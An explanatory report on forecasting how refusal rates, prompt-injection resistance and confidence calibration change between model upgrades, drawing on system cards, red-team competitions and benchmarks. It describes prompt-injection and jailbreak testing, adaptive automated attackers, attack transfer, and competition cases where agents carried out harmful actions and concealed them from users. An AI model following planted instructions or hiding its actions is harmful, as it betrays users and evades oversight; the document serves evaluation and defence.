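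Some of D may be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same request. When Chen and colleagues ran one version of GPT-3.5 twice on opinion polls, 7.0% of its answers differed, so a D of 8% might be mostly noise. Running the incumbent twice would show how much disagreement to expect without an upgrade. D also depends on the requests in the fixed set. A set of borderline cases will give a much higher D than ordinary traffic, where most requests are far from the boundary.

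Deployment simulation already produces the data for this calculation when both models answer the same prefixes. In the GPT-5.6 forecast, OpenAI reports rates but not how many prefixes changed label. It predicted that Sol would violate the content policies about as often as GPT-5.5, which could be true whether few or many labels changed.

### Turning a test score into a predicted rate

OpenAI introduced challenging prompts after its models had come close to perfect scores on older tests. It chose cases that existing models handled badly, so the test is weighted towards old weaknesses. It may not detect a candidate's failures on requests that its predecessors handled well.

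To get from a failure rate on the test to a rate in ordinary use, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

log *q* = *α* log *x* + *β*

Here *x* is the failure rate on the challenging prompts and *q* is the rate in production traffic. The researchers chose the *α* and *β* that best fit GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then entered GPT-5.4's test result to predict its production rate. If the slope, *α*, is 0, the test result has no effect on the prediction. If it is 1, halving the test failure rate halves the predicted production rate.

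| Non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on challenging prompts | 11.4% | 16.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Observed in use, per 100,000 replies | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

The first three models give a slope of about 0.8. GPT-5.4 made no errors, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used Jeffreys smoothing, which in effect adds half a failure. The line then predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, about a sixteenth of the observed rate.

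That prediction of 0.7 depended more on the number of test prompts than on GPT-5.4's behaviour. Working backwards from it suggests that the test had about 300 prompts. If GPT-5.4 had failed one of them, the line would have predicted about 1.8. Predicting the observed 11.4 would have required about 15 failures. Another common smoothing method, which adds a whole failure to the count instead of half, would have nearly doubled the forecast.

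Non-violent wrongdoing was one of nine categories for which the researchers could compare the line with deployment simulation.

| GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | Line from challenging prompts | Simulation | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
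| Sexual content | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The simulation's predictions were closer in six categories and the line's in three. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error in how they had calculated the line's predictions. These figures use the corrected predictions, which were more accurate than the originals.

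For sexual content, the fitted line has a slope of about −1, so worse test results predict fewer violations in use. The slope is negative because GPT-5.2 had the best test result of the three earlier models but the highest violation rate in use. GPT-5.4 then did worse than GPT-5.2 on the test, failing 6.7% of prompts instead of 3.9%. The line therefore predicted that violations in use would fall from 88.7 to 53.9, but they rose to 110.2. The line for violent wrongdoing also has a negative slope. With only three points, one unusual model is enough to reverse the slope.

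None of the earlier models had failed any of the extremism prompts, so there were no failures to fit. The method still forecast 0.1, and the actual figure was more than thirty times higher.

The test also changes. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI gives GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failure rates of 1.0% and 0.7% on non-violent wrongdoing. Its earlier figures were 16.3% and 7.7%. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that it retests the latest versions of older models. Anyone using the line would have to refit it whenever the test changes.

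### Predicting only the direction

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which failures will become more common. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI used its tests on representative prompts primarily to look for worrying regressions. A developer can predict the direction of a change without fitting a line. If the candidate fails more of the challenging prompts than the incumbent did, the developer predicts that violations in use will rise.

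Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine categories across three upgrades, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which gives 27 changes.

| Directions predicted correctly | All changes (27) | Rate moved by at least 1.5x (13) | Smaller changes (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Challenging prompts | 16 | 7 | 9 |

The simulation predicted large changes very well. Neither method did much better than chance on small changes, but this matters less because small changes are often partly noise.

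Three of the challenging prompts' wrong predictions were on extremism, where every model scored perfectly. The prompts therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 17 of 24 changes and the challenging prompts on 16. For large changes, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 and the prompts on 7. Counting these predictions as wrong is fair, because a test that every model passes gives no warning of a change. But a harder set of extremism prompts might have removed most of the simulation's lead.

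Chance could also explain the overall gap. Only one of the two methods was right on eight of the changes, and the simulation was right on six of those. Eight fair coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

When both methods agreed, their predictions were no more accurate than the simulation's predictions overall. The methods predicted the same direction for 19 changes and were right on 14, or 74%, which is also the simulation's success rate on all 27 changes. Both methods rely on past conversations, so they can easily make the same mistake.

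The clearest example of a wrong forecast is sexual content in the upgrade from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Failures on challenging prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, and the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000, but the observed rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Among the 13 large changes, this was the only one whose direction the simulation got wrong. The simulation predicted a fall in all nine categories for this upgrade, but three rose.

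GPT-5.2's simulated rate was much higher on what appear to be its own conversations, which suggests that the conversations had changed more than the model had. Users may have contributed to that change. OpenAI had noted that one version of GPT-5.2 refused fewer requests for mature content, which gives people who notice a reason to ask for more. However, the comparison covers only the Thinking version, and Williams and colleagues mention that OpenAI adjusted system prompts during these deployments. If users did respond this way, a forecast of refusals would have to include the extra requests people make when a model refuses less, and replaying old requests can't capture those.

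### Why gore got worse on one measure only

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that the score for gore on challenging prompts fell from 0.800 for GPT-5.5 to 0.708 for Sol, and describes the results as otherwise similar. This doesn't contradict the simulation, where the only significant changes were in sexual content and mental health.

The fall on the test may be due to chance. All seven gore scores in the card are multiples of 1/65, to three decimal places, which suggests the set has 65 prompts. GPT-5.5 would then have failed 13 of them and Sol 19. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. The evidence of a real fall is stronger for the cheaper models, Terra and Luna, which would have failed 26 and 27.

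Even if Sol does worse on these prompts, that may have little effect on the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's gore policy covers only gratuitously gory content, while violent role-play and help with violent acts fall under other policies. In the earlier study, the same category (then called "violence") occurred in only 13.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies.

A real increase would also be hard to detect at that rate. Suppose each simulation had 100,000 replies, with 14 violations from GPT-5.5 and 20 from Sol, roughly the same proportional rise as on the test. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time, so the difference would not have been significant in OpenAI's test. The true rise could be even smaller, because the line fitted to the three earlier models has a slope of about 0.4 for this category. At that slope, a 46% increase in test failures would correspond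 to an increase of about 16% in use.

The challenging prompts are still useful here because they concentrate hard cases. A developer that wants to know whether Sol handles requests for gore worse than GPT-5.5 would learn more from a few hundred of them than from a much larger sample of ordinary traffic. But it needs ordinary traffic to estimate how often users will see any difference.

### The late adjustment to GPT-6.2

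Developers sometimes move a refusal boundary shortly before release. OpenAI adjusted the boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after finding them less resistant to jailbreaks. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated and quotes the sentence about it from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), but that sentence doesn't give the size of the regression or the effect of the adjustment on harmless requests.

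Before changing what a model refuses, a developer has to confirm that the regression is real. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on a test that combines known jailbreaks with disallowed requests, but OpenAI investigated and found that some of the apparent failures were grading errors. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested the model on jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and also ran new automated attacks. The retest alone could show whether old weaknesses had returned, but would miss new ones.

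A forecast made before a late adjustment describes a model that nobody will use. In the household-chemicals example, suppose the developer correctly predicts 16 harmful answers and 225 over-refusals at a limit of 2.0, then lowers the limit to 1.5. The adjusted model would give 7 harmful answers and 661 over-refusals, so the forecast would be too high by a factor of more than two for harmful answers and too low by a factor of almost three for over-refusals.

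The developer can avoid this by running the adjusted model on the same prefixes with the same graders, and publishing the new forecast beside the old one. The difference between the two estimates the adjustment's effect. If the developer discards the old forecast, outsiders can't tell whether the update was necessary or just convenient. Keeping both also helps readers avoid counting a forecast as a failure when the predicted rise didn't happen because the developer acted on it.

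If the adjustment was aimed at jailbreaks, rerunning a random sample of traffic would probably show little change in harmful compliance, because deliberate attacks are rare in such a sample. Over-refusals could increase much more, but a simulation that grades only disallowed content would not show the increase.

For the newest models, the refusal boundary also differs between users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a small, separately approved group, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 0.5% of harmless requests from most users and 10% from flagged ones. If flagged users send 1% of the requests, the average is about 0.6%. If the developer flags more accounts and their share rises to 2%, the average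 rises to about 0.7%, even though the model hasn't changed. A forecast of over-refusal therefore has to state how many users will face each boundary, or give a separate rate for each group.

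## How are changes in resistance to prompt injection anticipated?

Replaying past conversations is a poor way to forecast resistance to prompt injection, because ordinary traffic contains few attacks. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains a planted instruction. A simulation with 200,000 prefixes would include about two attacks, and a model that follows half of all planted instructions would resist both a quarter of the time. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI uses deployment simulation to forecast disallowed content and misaligned behaviour, but reports only test scores for prompt injection.

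A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem, because attackers adapt. Most users ask a new model for much the same things as before, but attackers will drop the attacks that no longer work and look for others. The attacks in old traffic were aimed at the model being replaced. The number of attacks also depends on what attackers stand to gain, so it may rise when a developer lets an assistant make payments, even if the model resists attacks equally well.

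A developer has little basis for predicting how many attacks will succeed in ordinary use. It can instead forecast the success rate if a particular kind of attacker gets a stated number of attempts at a model with particular tools and safeguards.

### How the number of attempts changes the rate

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

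1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model resists 99% of prompt injection attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A success rate therefore means little unless the developer also states the number of attempts.

Real results can differ greatly from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

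| Attempts | Claude Opus 4.5, measured | Formula with *p* = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is close at 10 attempts but far too high at 100, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In a test where attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, the average success rate is 1%, as in the first example. With 10 attempts per scenario, attackers break 6.5% of the scenarios on average. With 100, they break almost 10%, which is the most they can reach. Whenever scenarios differ in difficulty, putting the average success rate into the formula gives too high a result for repeated attempts.

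Attackers who learn from their failures have the opposite effect, raising the curve above the formula. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, an attacker succeeds at least once in 10 attempts 43% of the time, compared with 9.6% if the chance stays at 1%. The two effects can partly cancel, so a curve that matches the formula doesn't prove that the attempts were independent.

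Testers who have a fixed collection of attacks can estimate the attack success rate for any smaller number of attempts. Suppose 3 out of 100 attacks work in one scenario. The chance that 15 attacks drawn at random include at least one of the three is 1 − (85 × 84 × 83)/(100 × 99 × 98), or about 39%. Averaging this probability over all scenarios gives one point on the curve. The method assumes that the attacker picks at random from the collection and does not learn. Estimating the rate for far more attempts than were tested, such as a million instead of 100, would require extreme-value extrapolation, which estimates very rare outcomes from the worst ones in a sample.

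### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

Testing a candidate model and the current one on the same fixed set of attacks makes them easy to compare. OpenAI used two such sets for several generations of models. "Connectors" contains known attacks that reach the model through connected services. The other set contains stronger attacks on web search and function-calling, in which a model operates other software. A perfect score is 1.

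| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |

Scores on the Connectors test improved greatly from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but they were then so close to perfect that the test could hardly measure further progress. OpenAI dropped both tests from the GPT-6 Astra card for this reason.

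A model can score perfectly on known attacks and still be vulnerable. Sol scored 1.000 on Connectors, but on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,810 attacks, attacks on it had an estimated success rate of 27.0% within 15 attempts.

In adaptive testing, the attacker sees how the model responds and tries again. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to do this automatically, using about as much computation as some of its largest post-training runs. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train the models it releases, and credits this with a sixfold reduction in Sol's failures on its hardest test of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Prompt injection, as the term is used here, covers only indirect attacks, in which the instructions are in outside material.

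Using the same attacker for training and testing can make a model look more secure than it is, because the model may have learned to resist that attacker in particular. OpenAI's jailbreak tests used a fixed set of prompts, half of them written by an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI does not mention a similar precaution in its account of the injection tests.

The results for Astra are consistent with this concern. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the share resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The formula converts these to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, only a 3.5-fold reduction. The tests also use different tasks and tools, so training against GPT-Red may not explain the whole difference. Still, a forecaster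 who relied on the internal test alone would probably have overestimated the improvement on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Results from adaptive attacks are harder to compare across releases. If the developer improves its automated attacker between two upgrades, a more secure model may score worse than its predecessor did. The developer therefore has to run both models against the same version of the attacker, with the same number of attempts.

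A test that allows only one message can also rank models differently from one that allows a whole conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models by the networking company Cisco. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 3.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, but in longer conversations the rates were 24.7% for GPT-5.4 and 16.2% for Opus 4.6. The rate in conversations also fell from 88.3% to 43.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast when Cisco switched on the model's reasoning mode. These were direct attacks by users, so the rates don't apply to instructions in web pages, but reports of tests on those attacks also need to state the conditions.

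### What developers publish about an upgrade

Anthropic's system cards contain much of what a conditional forecast would need. In VentureBeat's comparison of what developers disclosed about Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, only Anthropic gave attack success rates for each surface (a setting where an agent can encounter an attack, such as coding or browsing). It also showed how the rates changed between 1 and 200 attempts, and with safeguards on and off. The rates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% to 78.6%, so readers could have learned little about any particular use from a single average.

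Anthropic's prompt injection tests for Opus 4.8 covered tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. VentureBeat reported that in the browser test, which had 129 environments and an adaptive attacker, attacks succeeded 31% of the time before safeguards were applied. A company choosing a browsing assistant needs the rate with safeguards on, while a developer comparing two models needs both rates, because better safeguards can hide a model's weaker resistance.

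OpenAI used to publish a single score for each test, but Astra's card gives Gray Swan's results at 1, 10 and 15 attempts. OpenAI says that Astra's safeguards were enabled, but not whether Sol's were. If they weren't, some of the fall from Sol's 27.0% to Astra's 8.5% comes from the safeguards and not from the new model.

How often a model fails also depends heavily on the route of the attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, and more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. A forecast based on chat would therefore be too optimistic for an agent that reads a user's email.

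Google published only relative improvements for Gemini 3, according to VentureBeat's earlier comparison, so readers can't tell how often attacks succeed.

On the injection tests OpenAI reported, no flagship model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor. The drop in jailbreak resistance with GPT-6.2, which Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) also describes, is a reason for caution about forecasting another improvement from that trend. It shows that a gain in robustness can partly disappear within three months, though it doesn't prove that resistance to injection fell as well.

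Cisco proposes that a developer should hold a new model for further review if the success rate of the most effective types of attack rises by more than three percentage points. This limit is too lenient when attacks rarely succeed, because a rise from 0.5% to 3.4% would pass even though the model had become almost seven times as vulnerable. At higher rates, a small test can't reliably detect a change of three points. Cisco's study had 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model if it divided them evenly. At a success rate of 16%, the standard error for one model would be nearly four points, so chance could easily produce a three-point difference between two versions. A limit on the ratio of the new success rate to the old one, reported with its uncertainty, would work better.

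### Do attacks carry over to the next model?

Developers often build fixed test sets from attacks that worked on earlier models. Such a set is useful for a candidate model only if some of the attacks transfer, meaning they also work on other models.

The best-known evidence on transfer comes from a public competition that Gray Swan organised and the UK AI Security Institute hosted. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded, according to The Decoder. Every system was compromised at least once.

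The reported rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Towards AI gives success rates for four scenario categories, from 7.0% for conflicting objectives to 17.1% for breaches of confidentiality. The overall rate of 3.4% is lower than the rate in any category, so the two sets of figures must count attempts differently. For example, one might count every message and the other every conversation. A forecaster who doesn't define an attempt could claim success using whichever count matches the forecast.

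In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou, the competition study's lead author, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models. Suppose a developer has 200 attacks that all beat the incumbent, and 60 of them beat the candidate. This does not show that the candidate is 70% more secure, because the developer chose attacks that had beaten the incumbent, and a transfer rate of 30% is normal even between models that are equally easy to attack. For a fair comparison, the developer could use attacks developed against other models.

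OpenAI acknowledges a similar bias in Astra's jailbreak tests, where it expected earlier models to do badly because the prompts were designed to beat them. The Gray Swan benchmark probably favours Astra less, because its attacks come from competitions held up to April 2026, before Sol or Astra was released. But this also means that no competitor had searched the released version of Astra for its particular weaknesses.

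Whether an attack transfers also depends on which model it first beat. In a later competition that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, worked on with Gray Swan and others, attacks that beat robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Old attacks are therefore more useful for detecting a regression than for measuring an improvement. Many attacks that beat the incumbent should also beat a weaker candidate, while most will fail against a stronger one, even though new attacks may still work on it.

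That later competition lasted three weeks and covered only indirect attacks. According to Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and concealed it from the user, so the rates would have been higher if every harmful action had counted.

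Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% is the attack success rate for a single attempt, so it isn't comparable to Astra's 8.5%. Over 15 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 74%.

### Does a more capable model resist better?

Resistance to prompt injection doesn't reliably rise with capability, unlike many of the safety scores in earlier sections. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that almost all agents in the first competition were vulnerable, regardless of their size or capability. In OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6, Terra scored 0.946 on attacks through search and function-calling, ahead of Sol, the larger flagship, at 0.910. Luna, the cheapest model, scored 0.897.

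Resistance to prompt injection improved greatly from GPT-5.1 to Astra as capability also rose, but OpenAI attributes much of the recent improvement to training against automated attacks. A forecaster would therefore learn more from how a developer trained the candidate to resist attacks than from its scores in mathematics or programming. An upgrade could also be more capable but less secure if new training for difficult tasks weakened its tendency to ignore planted instructions. The developer would notice this only if it tested for it.

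### Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks, including indirect prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives success rates within 15 attacks. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

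| Model | Attack success rate within 15 attacks |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

Anthropic's models were close behind the two from Google. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. This matters to companies that host a model themselves, because they don't automatically get the safeguards a developer places around its own product.

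A developer's past results can be a poor predictor of how its next model will perform. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable of the 13 models in the indirect-attack competition, and its Gemini 4 Argon is now the least vulnerable in the tracker. The two tests differ, and Google released other models in between, but a forecast that assumed Google would keep its earlier rank would have been badly wrong.

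The tracker could give outsiders the previous model's attack success rate as a baseline for each upgrade, as long as Gray Swan tests old and new models with the same attacks. If it adds stronger attacks, it will have to retest the old models. Otherwise, a rise in the success rate from 2.3% to 5% could be due to either a less resistant model or the stronger attacks.

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has commercial ties to companies in the ranking. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the developers Gray Swan serves, and notes that co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Gray Swan also developed 12 of its new benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's Nemotron still came last on prompt injection. Developers who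 use Gray Swan's attacks to strengthen their models may also do better on its tests than against other attackers. A second tracker with different attackers would help to show whether this happens.

### Checking the forecast after release

Successful attacks in ordinary use are hard to count because the victim may not notice them. In all 8,648 successful attacks in the indirect-attack competition, the agent concealed what it had done. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a forecast was right.

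Repeating the test is a more reliable way to check a forecast. Before release, a developer might predict that a specified attacker, with 15 attempts per scenario and safeguards on, will succeed in 8.5% of new coding scenarios. After release, an outside team writes the scenarios and runs the attacker, and the developer compares the observed success rate with the prediction. This directly checks the forecast under those conditions, but not whether real attackers resemble the one in the test.

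The precision of this check depends mainly on the number of scenarios. With 40 scenarios and a true rate of 8.5%, the attacker would usually succeed in zero to seven of them, so a result of two (5%) or six (15%) would not refute the forecast. Making thousands more attempts in the same 40 scenarios would help much less than adding new scenarios, because attempts in one scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

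The developer may also change the product after release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI planned to run automated red-teaming continuously, and to reproduce, fix and retest jailbreaks as people reported them. If it treats prompt injections the same way, they should succeed less often over time. To score the forecast fairly, OpenAI would have to keep the released version and test both it and the repaired one.

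Bounties, which pay people for finding new attacks, bring in attackers whom the developer didn't choose. But the organiser must record failed attempts as well as successful ones to calculate a success rate. Gray Swan's indirect-attack competition recorded about 31 attempts for each success. A developer could predict that number for its next model. Comparing the two models would be fair only if similar people took part for similar prizes, since a larger prize may attract more skilled attackers.

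Incident reports give only a minimum count of successful attacks. A developer that confirms 12 in a month may have missed many more. Monitoring could find more of them. OpenAI already monitors all tool-using work by the released version of Astra for misaligned behaviour, and a similar monitor could look for planted instructions and check whether the agent followed them. The developer would first have to measure what share of attacks the monitor misses. If it caught 80 of 100 test attacks and then found 40 successful attacks in use, the best estimate of the total would be 50. That estimate is likely to be too low, because real attackers have a reason to avoid the monitor and the testers' attacks may be easier to detect.

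## How are changes in a model's calibration anticipated?

Confidence calibration is a property of many answers together, so a grader can't judge it from a single reply, as it can a refusal. Even a well-calibrated model should be wrong one time in ten when it is 90% confident. A forecast therefore has to predict how often the candidate model will be right at each level of confidence.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

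ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 200 answers at 90% confidence and 150 of them are right. Its accuracy in that bin is 75%, so the gap is 15 points. If the test has 1,000 answers, the bin has a fifth of the weight and adds 3 points to the error.

The formula ignores the direction of each gap. If the incumbent's confidence was 10 points too low and the candidate's is 10 points too high, the error is the same for both, but users would now trust answers they should check.

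A low calibration error doesn't prove that a model's confidence is useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy. If it is right 75% of the time and states 75% for every answer, its calibration error is zero, but users can't tell which answers to doubt. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does detect this. Lower scores are better. The model would score 0.188, while one that stated 95% for half its answers and 55% for the rest, and was right at those rates, would score 0.148.

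### Numbers, wording and abstention

An upgrade can change one way a model expresses confidence without changing the others. Testers can ask a model for a number, or read the probability it assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question. Most users see only the wording of an answer, such as "The museum closes at six" or "I think it closes at six, but check". A model can also abstain by replying "I don't know", which removes the question from the calibration calculation. Abstaining more often can therefore lower the calibration error even if the model could answer no more questions correctly than before.

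A model's stated confidence may not track its chance of being correct. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicted whether a model would answer or abstain far better than it predicted whether the answer would be correct.

### Why a more accurate model can be worse calibrated

Suppose the old model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with an average confidence of 75%, and the new one answers 80 correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Accuracy has improved by 10 points, but overconfidence has grown from 5 points to 15.

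Post-training can change a model's calibration. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, accurate probabilities give the lowest loss. If the next word is "yes" 70% of the time, a model that gives "yes" a 70% probability has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.76. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that if scaling a model's higher probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum.

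Post-training usually optimises something other than calibration. In 2023 OpenAI published calibration curves for GPT-4 on multiple-choice exam questions, in which the calibration error rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after it.

A forecaster who knows how a model will be post-trained can guess whether its calibration will improve or worsen. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The original version and one trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version that had also learned to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The paper's theory predicts this because the loss used in preference training, unlike those used in the earlier stages, doesn't reward accurate probabilities. However, three versions of one small model are weak evidence about a flagship model.

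Reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong tasks has a similar weakness. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* points out that this training rewards a lucky guess as much as a confident correct answer and scores abstaining the same as an error.

An upgrade can also improve calibration. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar probability.

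Developers can also repair calibration. Researchers can often read a well-calibrated confidence from a model's internal calculations even when its stated confidence is too high. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports that training the open model Qwen3-14B to state this internal confidence cut its calibration error from 17.8 points to 2.4 on familiar kinds of factual questions and from 54.2 to 11.3 on unfamiliar kinds. A developer that added such a step late in development would have to redo any earlier calibration forecast.

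### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that models guess like this partly because guessing improves scores on the tests developers care about.

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, the expected score is *p* for guessing and zero for abstaining, so guessing is always at least as good. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

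They propose that each question should state a confidence target, *t*, and that a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, an error costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, and one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

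On this argument, a developer that has optimised the candidate harder for benchmarks that mark answers only as right or wrong should expect fewer abstentions and more confident errors. The argument supports a forecast of direction only, because it is about incentives and doesn't show how strongly they affect any particular model. Developers can also train against these incentives.

The same paper predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has not had post-training will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This prediction can't be applied to the finished product, which may have learned to abstain on those questions.

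### Measurements on 2026 models

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve a problem, had them solve it, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right. The test had 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles.

| Calibration error, in points | GPT-5.4, before → after solving | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before → after solving |
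|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 19.5 → 19.4 | 7.1 → 7.7 |
| Mathematics | 38.1 → 31.5 | 18.8 → 10.8 |
| Logic | 48.3 → 28.6 | 34.1 → 47.2 |

On logic puzzles, solving the problem made GPT-5.4's confidence much more accurate and Sonnet 4.6's much less accurate. Both changes are too large to be sampling error. A forecast based on only one of these models would have been wrong about the other, and an average over the three subjects would have hidden the difference.

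Kale also repeated the test in Marathi, an Indian language. Calibration changed little when the questions were translated, but it was substantially worse on 201 new questions about local events. A forecast based on standard English test questions may therefore not hold for people who ask about their own region.

These results compare confidence before and after an answer, not confidence at low and high reasoning effort. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that longer reasoning makes an answer more internally consistent, and that the model then reports more confidence whether or not the answer is right.

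*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually made the probabilities they assigned to their answers less well calibrated, in one case raising the calibration error on visual mathematics problems from 4.7 to 20.0 points. But when the researchers measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed, reasoning improved calibration in all 16 comparisons. If an upgrade changes the default reasoning effort, the developer can't assume which way calibration will move and has to test the candidate at the effort level users will get.

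### What developers test before release

Developers measure factual errors more often than calibration. In an exchange of tests with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) ran two sets of factual questions on both companies' models and counted right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. The invented results below show why all three counts matter.

| 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with no penalty | Score with a 9-point penalty |
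|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 45 | 45 | 10 | 45 | −360 |
| Cautious model | 15 | 15 | 70 | 15 | −120 |

The real results had a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70% of the questions, while o3 gave more right answers and more wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one correct answer each, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

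OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their uncertainty. The equal ratios only weakly support this, because a model that abstained at random would also keep its ratio unchanged. If the Claude models could have answered as many questions correctly as o3, well-chosen abstentions should have raised their ratio, but they may have been able to answer fewer.

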